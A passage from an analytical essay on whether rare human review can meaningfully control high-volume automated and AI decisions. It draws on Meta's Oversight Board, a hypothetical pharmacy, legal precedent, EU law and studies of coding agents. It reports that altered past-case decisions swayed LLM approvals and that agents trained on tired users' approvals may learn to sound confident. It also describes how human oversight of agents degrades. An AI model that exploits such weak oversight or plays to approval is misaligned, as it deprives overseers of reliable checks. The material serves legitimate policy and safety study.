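If each ruling takes an hour, 604 rulings take 604 hours, compared with 36,500 hours for deciding every conflict separately at six minutes each. The second year brings only about 250 new kinds of conflict that need rulings. But at b = 0.9, the rulings would take 101,000 hours, almost three times as long as deciding every conflict separately. With these figures, rulings save time only if b is below about 0.82.

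Several things push b toward 1. New drugs create conflicts that nobody has ruled on, and a service that expands into new kinds of work meets new difficulties, as Waymo did when it entered new cities. People who want to get around a ruling will look for cases just outside it. Finally, b rises if the pharmacists consider small differences between patients important enough to need a new ruling.

The pharmacy can estimate b by counting rulings as cases accumulate. If it needed 100 rulings for the first 10,000 conflicts and 200 for the first 40,000, then b = log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5. If it needed 350 for the first 40,000 instead, b is about 0.9. There seem to be no published measurements of b for an escalation system, so it would be risky to plan staffing around 0.5.

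A low measured b can also be misleading. Software that treats every antibiotic case as alike will rarely find a new kind, so b will look small even when a pharmacist would have noticed differences. To rule this out, pharmacists have to check a random sample of the cases the software settled by citing a ruling.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The largest public attempt to govern many decisions through a few rulings is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals.

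Meta applies the Board's decision on a post to other "identical content with parallel context" where this is technically and operationally possible. The Board also recommends changes to the rules, and it issued 48 such recommendations in 2024. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains that these recommendations, unlike the Board's decisions on posts, don't bind Meta. Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

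In a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, the Board recommended that Meta allow some posts of this kind, behind a warning screen, when users share them to raise awareness of abuse. In the three months from December 2024, Meta identified over 15,000 pieces of content that met the new criteria, including some it would previously have removed.

The Board chooses which appeals to hear and has limited capacity, so it would issue about the same number of decisions whether the appeals raised 65 kinds of dispute or 65,000. Its 65 decisions therefore don't show that b is small. Its influence on the remaining appeals depends mainly on whether Meta adopts its recommendations.

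According to the annual report, 74% of the 317 recommendations since 2021 are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". This is a generous grouping. As of August 2025, published information demonstrated that Meta had fully implemented 60 of them, fewer than one in five, and had partly implemented another 47. Meta was still working on 89, and for 47 more it reported implementation or existing practice without publishing evidence. (These four groups add up to 77% of the 315 recommendations in the report's table, so the headline figure doesn't quite match.)

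Newer figures are similar. The Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, claims that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, a figure that probably still includes work in progress. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In the report's appendix, Meta classes 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and plans no further updates on the other two.

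Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't withdraw money already committed, which protects the Board's judgment in individual cases. But the Board acknowledges that it relies on Meta to answer its questions, accept its recommendations and provide information about their effects. A pharmacy's panel would be in the same position if the company that runs the software also controlled the records showing whether the software followed the panel's rulings.

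### The ruling on "shaheed"

The Board's opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", is the best example of one human judgment changing a great many automated and routine decisions. Meta prohibits praise of people it has designated as dangerous, such as terrorists. It treated any use of "shaheed" for such a person as praise and removed the post, even if it was a news report. The word also has neutral uses, and in some communities it is a personal name. Meta thought the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase.

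According to the Oversight Board, Meta began to reconsider this rule in 2020, but its staff couldn't agree on a new one. In February 2023 Meta asked the Board for a policy opinion. This request escalated a whole class of cases in which Meta's duty to keep praise of terrorists off its platforms conflicted with its duty to let people speak.

In March 2024 the Board recommended ending the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove such a post only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry a weapon, or a reference to a designated event such as a terrorist attack. Even then, Meta should make exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

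Meta had suggested six signals, and it tested the Board's shorter list of three before accepting it. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* describes how staff applied the proposed guidance to a sample of real posts from countries where the word was common. They found that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to adopt the rule in full. The pharmacy could likewise apply each new ruling to a few hundred old cases before the software uses it on patients.

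The Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing "shaheed" was 19.5% higher after the change. It compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. The increase is consistent with the ruling having worked, but the comparison has no control group. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, and those deaths would probably have increased use of the word anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the additional posts praised violence.

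The new rule is harder to apply than the old one, which only required checking for a word next to a name. Meta warned that it may be difficult at scale to tell whether a post is neutral discussion when it includes a photograph of a designated person holding a weapon. Outsiders would need accuracy figures by language to find out whether moderators and software apply the rule correctly in Arabic, but Meta declined the Board's request for them. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, also criticized Meta's response to the opinion as vague and lacking in transparency.

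The opinion took 13 months, partly because the Board paused publication after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023 to check that its advice still held. Meta changed the rule roughly half a year later. Such rulings can improve millions of later decisions, but they are far too slow for a patient waiting at the counter. The pharmacy would still need someone to decide the first case of each kind immediately, perhaps with a provisional ruling that a panel reviews later.

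### How rulings go wrong

Meta's old ban stretched a rule against praising terrorists beyond its purpose by prohibiting a word that people sometimes use to praise them. Software could stretch the antibiotic ruling in the same way, and an agent could stretch the broad standing permissions that some software users grant. A ruling is safer if the pharmacist also writes down what would have changed the decision, such as a risk of anything worse than nausea.

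Circumstances and rules can also change after a ruling. In a case about the 2022 protests in Iran, the Board persuaded Meta to allow the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", in the context of those protests. The ruling didn't settle what the phrase would mean at another time. In January 2025 Meta itself changed many of its rules, dropping some protections for gay people and women, and the Board made 17 recommendations in response, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

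Keeping rulings up to date takes people's time, which the growth model leaves out. In the data that Lu and colleagues used, a policy change altered the correct label of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. If changes in drug guidance affected a fifth of the pharmacy's 604 rulings each year, pharmacists would have to reconsider about 120 old rulings as well as making about 250 new ones. To find those 120, they would need a record of which guidance each ruling relied on.

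Even a sound and current ruling can lead to a bad decision if a machine misjudges how a new case compares with it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with refund and warranty requests that were close calls under the policies of nine companies and agencies. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. The researchers showed AI models each request alongside three copies with some facts changed.

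When the near-copies had no recorded decision, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests next to strong cases than next to weak ones, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Reasoning from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, may explain why. It treated having ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience compared with other guests having none. A pharmacy that shows its AI reviewer a dramatic precedent to help it recognize ordinary emergencies as urgent may therefore make them seem less urgent.

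The recorded decisions had a separate effect. Changing them from "deny" to "approve", with the facts unchanged, raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. The most capable Claude and GPT models showed no tendency to follow the recorded decisions, so better models may resist mistaken precedents. When a search program chose the past cases from a store, reversing the stored decisions still changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points. The effect was 15.6 points even when the store held no near-copies of the request, so a wrong ruling can influence cases it doesn't cover.

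The most serious failure occurs when software repeats a mistaken human ruling. When Meta's reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy it finds. In one case the Oversight Board examined, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police beating someone. Of the 215 users who appealed against its removal, 98% won, but each successful appeal corrected the decision about only one post, and the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

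Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several remedies. Automatic alerts detect sudden rises in appeals, and some teams use an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a banked item after a few successful appeals so that people can review it again. This is a good design for any system of rulings because each reversal counts against the ruling. However, Meta refused to publish how often its banks contain mistakes under each policy.

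Rulings need not increase the average number of errors. If pharmacists are wrong 2% of the time, they will get about 20 of the day's 1,000 conflicts wrong whether they decide each one or make rulings that software applies correctly. When they decide case by case, the errors fall on different kinds of patient each day, whereas a wrong ruling affects the same kind of patient every time. If the antibiotic ruling were wrong and nobody noticed for 30 days, it would affect 1,200 patients. But a repeated error is easier to find by sampling, and correcting the ruling fixes it for all later patients. Pharmacists can also spend longer on a ruling than on a single case.

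### Whether one case can settle another

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, gives a reason to doubt the whole method. He argues that a consideration that favors an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if the borrower learns that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the lender, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one.

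Such reversals will occur at the pharmacy. A patient's insistence that they need a medicine today usually counts in favor of supplying it, but it may count against supplying it if the medicine is addictive and the patient shows signs of dependence. Software that learned from earlier rulings to treat insistence as a reason to supply would then be most confident in the cases where it was most wrong. If reversals were everywhere, no ruling could safely cover another case, and b would effectively be 1.

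Lawyers have a practical reply, because courts reason from precedent without assuming that a fact always counts the same way. A judge can distinguish an earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference. In some formal models of precedent, which Yao and colleagues mention, a past decision binds a later case only if the later case is at least as strong for the side that won. Under this rule, the antibiotic ruling covers a patient with a worse infection and the same risk of nausea. If pregnancy counts against supplying the drug, the ruling doesn't cover a patient who is also pregnant, so that case goes to a pharmacist.

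Dancy could answer that "at least as strong" already assumes that each fact counts for the same side in every case. That is fair, so someone has to notice when a fact counts for the opposite side. Hart's account of rules, as Caputo presents it, suggests that such reversals may be uncommon, because most applications of a rule fall in a core of clear cases rather than a fringe of doubtful ones. If the same is true of drug conflicts, rulings can cover the core while people handle the fringe. Particularism would then be a reason not to extend a ruling far from its original facts, and checking a sample of settled cases would show how often reversals occur.

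Precedent also gives people in similar positions similar, predictable treatment, a benefit that particularists tend to discount. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's observation that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Consistency offers some reassurance to patients who would otherwise depend on which pharmacist was on duty, but it is no benefit when a rule gives everyone the same harmful medicine. A pharmacist should therefore be able to suspend a ruling when a case looks dangerous, without waiting for a panel to overturn it.

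The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can often agree on a case without agreeing on the principle behind it. This makes rulings easier to reach. For example, two pharmacists may both supply a risky antibiotic, one to save the patient's life and the other because the patient chose to take the risk. But they would disagree about an unconscious patient, who can't make that choice. If they record only their decision, software can't tell that their agreement doesn't extend to that case.

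### Building a library of cases for AI

In *Case Repositories* (2023), University of Washington researchers funded by OpenAI propose using such agreements to guide AI systems in general. According to Caputo, the team started with real legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts which facts would change how an AI should respond, such as whether the users of a mobile game were minors. A language model then varied those facts to produce many new cases, and members of the public judged the AI's possible responses to them.

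Varying one fact at a time addresses the problem of Hart's hat, because when near-identical cases get different answers, the fact that differs is the one that mattered. It could also reveal some of Dancy's reversals before they do harm. However, the method only tests facts that the experts think to vary.

Caputo, who wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team, reports that nobody had used the repository to train a language model. More recent systems consult past cases when they make a decision, without retraining, as CaseLaw does. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) applies the idea to appeals in online commerce, where a model retrieves earlier cases in which one person corrected another's decision. Yao and colleagues report that an earlier test of this approach, *Case Law Grounding* (2023), found that past decisions guided judgments better than general rules did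 in most of the online communities it covered. But a community's past decisions carry over its prejudices as well as its good sense, so the choice of whose rulings to include matters as much as the method for applying them.

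## Whether rare human review is real control or only a symbol

Symbolic review is human review that exists formally but seldom changes an outcome or a later decision. Some critics think that escalation at high volume is bound to end up this way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can examine only a roughly fixed number of cases, so as automated decisions multiply, people see a shrinking share of them.
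2. Reviewing such a small share changes few outcomes.
3. The review still makes the system look accountable, which helps it win acceptance.
4. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer.
5. Rare review may therefore be worse than no review.

The argument draws mainly on three scholars, who studied social media, government software and accidents with automated machines. No single critic makes all of it.

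### Theater, false security and blame

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) argues that content moderation decisions made at such scale and speed are more than a sum of individual rulings, and that reviewing them one by one produces "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability". Douek rejects the common picture of content moderation as a kind of court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and platforms become accountable by giving users more rights of appeal. The decisions that matter most come earlier, for example when a platform chooses how confident its software must be before it removes a post. A review of the article in the legal journal Jotwell concludes that regulators should learn from administrative law instead of from the courts.

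For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. When people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security and lend legitimacy to flawed software. An agency can adopt the software because a person is nominally in charge, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the results. The policies remain popular, and Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government.

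The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Headlines blamed human error, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

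Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges. The driver could brake, so she bore some blame. Elish objects that focusing on the nearest person hides others who had as much control or more, such as the engineers and managers who designed the test.

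Weak review thus plausibly misleads the public and hurts reviewers, but whether it is worse than no review depends on what a company would do if it couldn't cite human review as a safeguard. Suppose human review catches five of a system's 100 harmful errors. If the company would otherwise have run a test before launch that removed 30, relying on review leaves 25 more errors. If it would otherwise have launched the system with no safeguard, review prevents five. Green's survey covers policies and research on how people use algorithms, so it can't show which case is more common.

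Kate Klonick, another legal scholar of online speech, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, published in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*. Klonick accepts much of the criticism, including that decisions about single posts often come too late, offer users too little, and are a poor way of telling a platform what to change. But Klonick objects that individual decisions are part of the system Douek wants to reform. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people uploaded altered copies of the video that Facebook's matching software missed. Staff chased the copies around the clock, and this work on individual posts led them to improve the automated system with a detection method that was harder to fool.

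Klonick also fears that users could lose the protections they already have if the matter is treated as a choice between individual rights and systemic reform. Douek's alternatives, which include annual plans, compliance reports and audits, could turn into theater too. Klonick cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that factory workers can start hiding what they do when they are watched more closely.

This reply refutes the claim that individual review is inherently symbolic, but it doesn't show that a particular company learns from its reviewers. Facebook's staff could change the detection software after Christchurch, but a reviewer who can only approve or reject the case on the screen has no such influence.

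### Whether rare means symbolic

Human review of a few cases can still prevent much of the harm if people see the right cases. Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's million daily decisions would kill a patient, and pharmacists examine 1,000 cases a day. If those 1,000 are picked at random, they will include a fatal decision about once every 50 days. If triage puts 16 of the 20 among them and the pharmacists catch nine in ten of those, they save about 14 patients a day. That prevents 72% of the deaths while changing only 0.0014% of all outcomes. The share of outcomes that review changes is therefore a poor measure of whether it matters.

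The critics have a stronger argument about growth. If requests rise a hundredfold and the same triage flags the same share, pharmacists will receive 100,000 cases a day, of which 1,600 are fatal. If they can still examine only 1,000 and take them in no particular order, those cases will include 16 fatal ones. The pharmacists will still save 14 patients a day, but there will be 2,000 fatal decisions, so they will prevent 0.7% of the deaths instead of 72%. To avoid this, the pharmacy has to get much better at ranking the flagged cases or hire more pharmacists, whose number is limited only by what the company is willing to pay.

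Defenders of rare review often point to top courts. The US Supreme Court hears around 60 cases a year, while American courts as a whole receive tens of millions. Yet its 1966 ruling in *Miranda v. Arizona*, that police must warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them, changed police work across the country. Lower courts had to follow the ruling, and every defendant the police had not warned had a reason to complain.

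The Court's rulings don't always work so well. It declared segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later only about 2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children, because local officials resisted. A rare ruling governs many cases only if others apply it and somebody notices when they don't. Rulings are easier to apply in software, since an operator can install one in every copy overnight. But the pharmacy's patients may not notice when a ruling isn't followed, because they don't know what its pharmacists have ruled and few have lawyers to find out.

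The comparison also leaves out the lower courts. By the time a dispute reaches the Supreme Court, human judges have usually considered it at least twice, and the Court takes cases mainly to settle points of law. It can leave most individual mistakes alone because other judges are there to correct them. The pharmacy has no earlier human review, so if its software decides a case wrongly and doesn't escalate it, no person has considered that patient.

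Rare review can also deter violations. If a company saves $10 each time it breaks a rule and reviewers examine one case in 1,000, a fine of more than $10,000 for each violation they find makes breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If software repeats a fault in 10,000 cases, reviewers will almost certainly see it at least once. Fines deter the people who pay for the software's development, not the software itself. This works only if the reviewers are independent of the company and somebody imposes the fine.

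### Four tests

Whether a particular service's review is symbolic is therefore a factual matter, and it can be measured. Four tests cover the ways in which review could make a difference:

| Test | What to measure | A bad result at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gravest cases reach a person in time? | Of all serious errors that anyone later discovers, the share that a reviewer saw before the deadline | Pharmacists had seen only three of 40 dangerous prescriptions before patients took the medicine |
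| Do reviewers reverse wrong answers? | The share of wrong seeded cases that they reverse, and the share of right ones that they leave alone | Pharmacists reverse 15% of the wrong decisions and 15% of the right ones |
| Do rulings change later decisions? | The share of later cases covered by a ruling in which the system follows it | A month after a ruling, the software follows it half the time |
| Does the reviewer have authority and information? | The share of reviewers' orders that others carry out, and the share of files that contain the facts needed to decide | Pharmacists can't see blood tests, or need a manager's permission to stop a delivery |

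The test of timing needs evidence from outside the escalation system, because a list of escalated cases leaves out every case the software failed to flag. Complaints, hospital records and random samples will reveal some of the missed cases.

Operators like to report how often reviewers overrule the machine, but this rate alone is weak evidence of real control. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and two pharmacists each overrule it in 5%. One overrules only the wrong decisions and corrects them all. The other overrules at random, so she corrects one in 20 of the wrong decisions and reverses correct ones in 4.75% of all cases. Operators can tell the two apart only by using cases with known answers, which also guard against the harmful overrides that Green describes.

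To test whether a ruling changed later decisions, an operator should compare the cases it covers with similar cases it doesn't cover. Otherwise the operator could mistake the effect of a software update or a change in the patients for the effect of the ruling.

Authority is the hardest of these to measure, because it may exist only on paper. The Polish client advisors who sorted job seekers could override the algorithm, but some of their managers discouraged them from doing so. An unannounced drill would reveal more about a reviewer's authority than a job description would. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist order the software to stop, then time how long it takes to stop and see whether anybody objects.

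Review can pass one test and fail another. The Oversight Board's opinion on "shaheed" changed how Meta treated a great many later posts, but it took more than a year, too late for most of the people whose posts Meta had removed in the meantime. Such review may seem like real control to someone who wants better rules and only a symbol to someone whose post was removed. There is also no agreed threshold for passing these tests. The fairest standard is probably a comparison with what would happen without the reviewers. An operator can learn this by withholding review from a random share of low-risk cases, though withholding it from dangerous ones would be unethical.

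### Control without approving every act

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reject the assumption behind the charge that rare human review is only symbolic, which is that people control a system by deciding its cases. In 2018 they published an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners had brought into the debate over autonomous weapons a few years earlier. They adapted their account from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons.

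They consider a system to be under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

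The pharmacy could test tracking by changing one fact at a time. For example, if a patient's record shows a pregnancy and the medicine could harm the fetus, the software should stop treating the request as routine. Tracing requires someone at the company who can explain how the software handles such requests and who answers for the result. Neither condition requires a person to approve each prescription. Approval isn't enough for control either, since a tired pharmacist who clicks "approve" 500 times a day may understand little of what the software does.

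This explains why control can survive when human review becomes rare. It also sets a demanding standard, because a company can't meet the tracing condition by naming a responsible manager who has no idea how the software works. Elish's crumple zones fail the condition because the blame goes to people who lacked the knowledge or power that responsibility requires.

The main objection is that designers can build in only the reasons they have thought of. When norms conflict, there may be no settled human reason for the system to track. Defenders can answer that a well-designed system would detect this and escalate. Escalation would then be one way the system stays under control, and it could be rare as long as such conflicts are rare.

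That answer works for conflicts the software can detect. Suppose the authorities order a town to evacuate, and hundreds of patients request a three-month supply of their medicines. The software has a rule against early refills, meant to prevent stockpiling. It has no information about the evacuation, so it doesn't detect a conflict between that rule and the duty to keep patients supplied, and it rejects every request with high confidence. Good design would prevent this only if someone had thought of evacuations. A person monitoring the overall pattern might notice that refusals in one town have risen twentyfold, and could then suspend the rule. Control at design time therefore needs people who monitor the system while it runs and have the power to change it.

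### What experienced users do

Programmers change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default but let users turn on automatic approval for all its actions. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned this on in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

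Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

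The Decoder's news report on the findings, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, gives them less weight and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they let about ten turns in eleven run without interruption. Many interruptions had nothing to do with safety. People stopped the agent in 32% of cases to correct it or supply missing technical context, in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. If new and experienced users had the same mix of reasons, corrections rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It did not measure how many mistakes users failed to notice.

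The agent's own questions are closer to escalation. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. So escalation need not consist of constant requests for permission, although Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

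Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Reviewing only those would mean checking one action in 125, but it would be more than symbolic because people would have a chance to prevent every irreversible mistake. In practice, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures rest on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

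Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August 2026, doubt that people can keep up this kind of monitoring, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when they have to step in. People who use AI agents also have to check the agent while getting their own work done, which gives them a reason to rush the checking. Programmers come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed some tests.

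They also describe how this could get worse over time. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent learns to sound confident, which gives users even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Some of it is programmers' own complaints, and one study measured brain activity in people who used AI to write essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while a long plan is already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but not impossible.

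The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to approve fewer, larger pieces of work, and Anthropic also says that a human in the approval chain isn't enough. They differ over whether users who stop approving each action are still watching skillfully or have stopped paying attention. A higher interruption rate can't show which is true. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that attention fades within a few hours, but there seem to be no comparable figures for the same users over months. Researchers could collect such figures by testing whether the same users catch planted errors in their tenth and 750th sessions.

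Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Novices also gave up far more often when a session ran into trouble. If good supervision depends on knowing the work, and handing the work to an agent erodes that knowledge, today's experienced users may be better supervisors than the people who replace them.

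### Whether everyone is owed a human answer

All four tests measure what review achieves for a system as a whole. Some people object that this misses the point, because anyone whom a machine seriously affects is owed an answer from another person. On this view, if the pharmacy refuses a patient medicine, the patient has a claim to explain their situation to someone who can understand it and change the decision, even if the software is usually right or pharmacists are busy preventing deaths elsewhere.

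EU law partly supports this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

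The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive for symbolic review. If a company adds an employee who approves whatever the software recommends, it can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, so the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The guidance and the ruling make the test of authority and information part of the law, but regulators still have to find out what reviewers do in practice.

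Giving people a right to a human answer on request takes far fewer staff than having humans review everything. Suppose the pharmacy refuses 2% of its million daily requests, or 20,000. Reviewing every refusal at six minutes each would take 2,000 hours a day, or about 417 pharmacists. If only one refused patient in 20 asks for a person, the pharmacy needs 21, as many as it already employs for norm conflicts. But it needs fewer pharmacists only because most refused patients don't ask, and some of them will be too ill or too busy to ask, or won't know they have the right.

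People who dispute a decision often seem to have a good case. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between people in the EU and social media platforms, has disagreed with the platforms 59% of the time. That rate can't be applied to all platform decisions, because most people accept most decisions, and those who dispute one probably have stronger cases than average. If a platform made a million decisions and people disputed 1,000, a 59% rate would mean 590 known errors, or 0.06% of the total. The number of errors among the undisputed decisions would remain unknown.

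The human answer mattered to the people who complained. But under the EU's Digital Services Act, such bodies can't bind a platform, so a ruling in a user's favor helps only if the platform carries it out.

Douek's earlier work, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), offers the best argument against prioritizing individual answers. It argues that platforms making decisions at this scale will always make mistakes, so the question is which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. The money spent answering 1,000 complaints could perhaps prevent 10,000 errors if engineers spent it on the software. A patient may accept this as policy and still feel wronged when no one will listen. Preventing errors and listening to patients are separate goals, and a service can meet both only by paying for both. It should at least not count politely answered complaints as prevented errors.

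### Limiting automation to what people can supervise

If a service can't pass the four tests at its present size, one response is to make it smaller. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to do this. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to the tendency to trust it too much, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. A company whose system makes far more decisions than anyone can oversee would struggle to show that it complies.

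According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The Act sets no general ratio of people to decisions. Its closest equivalent applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the number of available reviewers limits the number of actions.

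Many AI agents may fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but are high-risk only if they are part of certain regulated products or are used in one of eight listed areas, such as justice or education. A company could run thousands of programming agents at once without the Act requiring human oversight of them.

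Some proposals would therefore limit groups of agents directly, like the cap on a group's escalations in *Law at the Speed of AI*. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes about ten actions and produces 2,400 words of output in a typical turn. Reading that would take around ten minutes, so someone with 20 agents, each finishing a turn every ten minutes, could read a twentieth of their output. At that pace, a person who had to read everything could supervise only one agent. The limit could be much higher if supervision meant approving plans and irreversible actions, so any such rule has to define supervision before it sets a number.

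Agents working together can also fail because one doesn't pass on information that another needs, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A supervisor who reads each agent's output separately may find nothing wrong. This is a reason to limit the size of a group even where a person could keep up with its members one at a time.

Limits can harm patients. If its 21 pharmacists examined every request, the pharmacy could serve about 1,000 patients a day instead of a million, and people who need medicine would wait longer or go without. More human control could also make the pharmacy less safe, even if safety was the reason for demanding it. Suppose the software does serious harm in ten of every million requests, and pharmacists working alone would do so in 50. Giving pharmacists half the requests would raise the expected number of seriously harmed patients from ten a day to 30.

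That comparison assumes the company knows the software's error rate and that the rate stays the same. A limit on volume protects patients when this assumption fails. If an update harms 1% of patients and nobody notices for a week, a service with a million requests a day harms 70,000 people, while one with 100,000 a day harms 7,000. Limits are therefore most valuable for systems that are new or change often and whose mistakes are irreversible.

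Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public could then review and reject the proposal. This avoids setting one limit for every system and would stop agencies from adding a reviewer as an afterthought. But it would also slow the adoption of useful software, and evidence from a trial may not hold once a service is a hundred times larger, so an agency would have to repeat the process as volume grows.

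Another reason for limits applies even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing over decisions does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A pharmacy that has dismissed most of its pharmacists may still have the legal right to switch off its software, but it would then have too few pharmacists to supply its patients. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge the AI's work. Reserving some prescriptions for pharmacists would serve the same purpose, but service would be slower and, where the software is better, there would be a few more errors.
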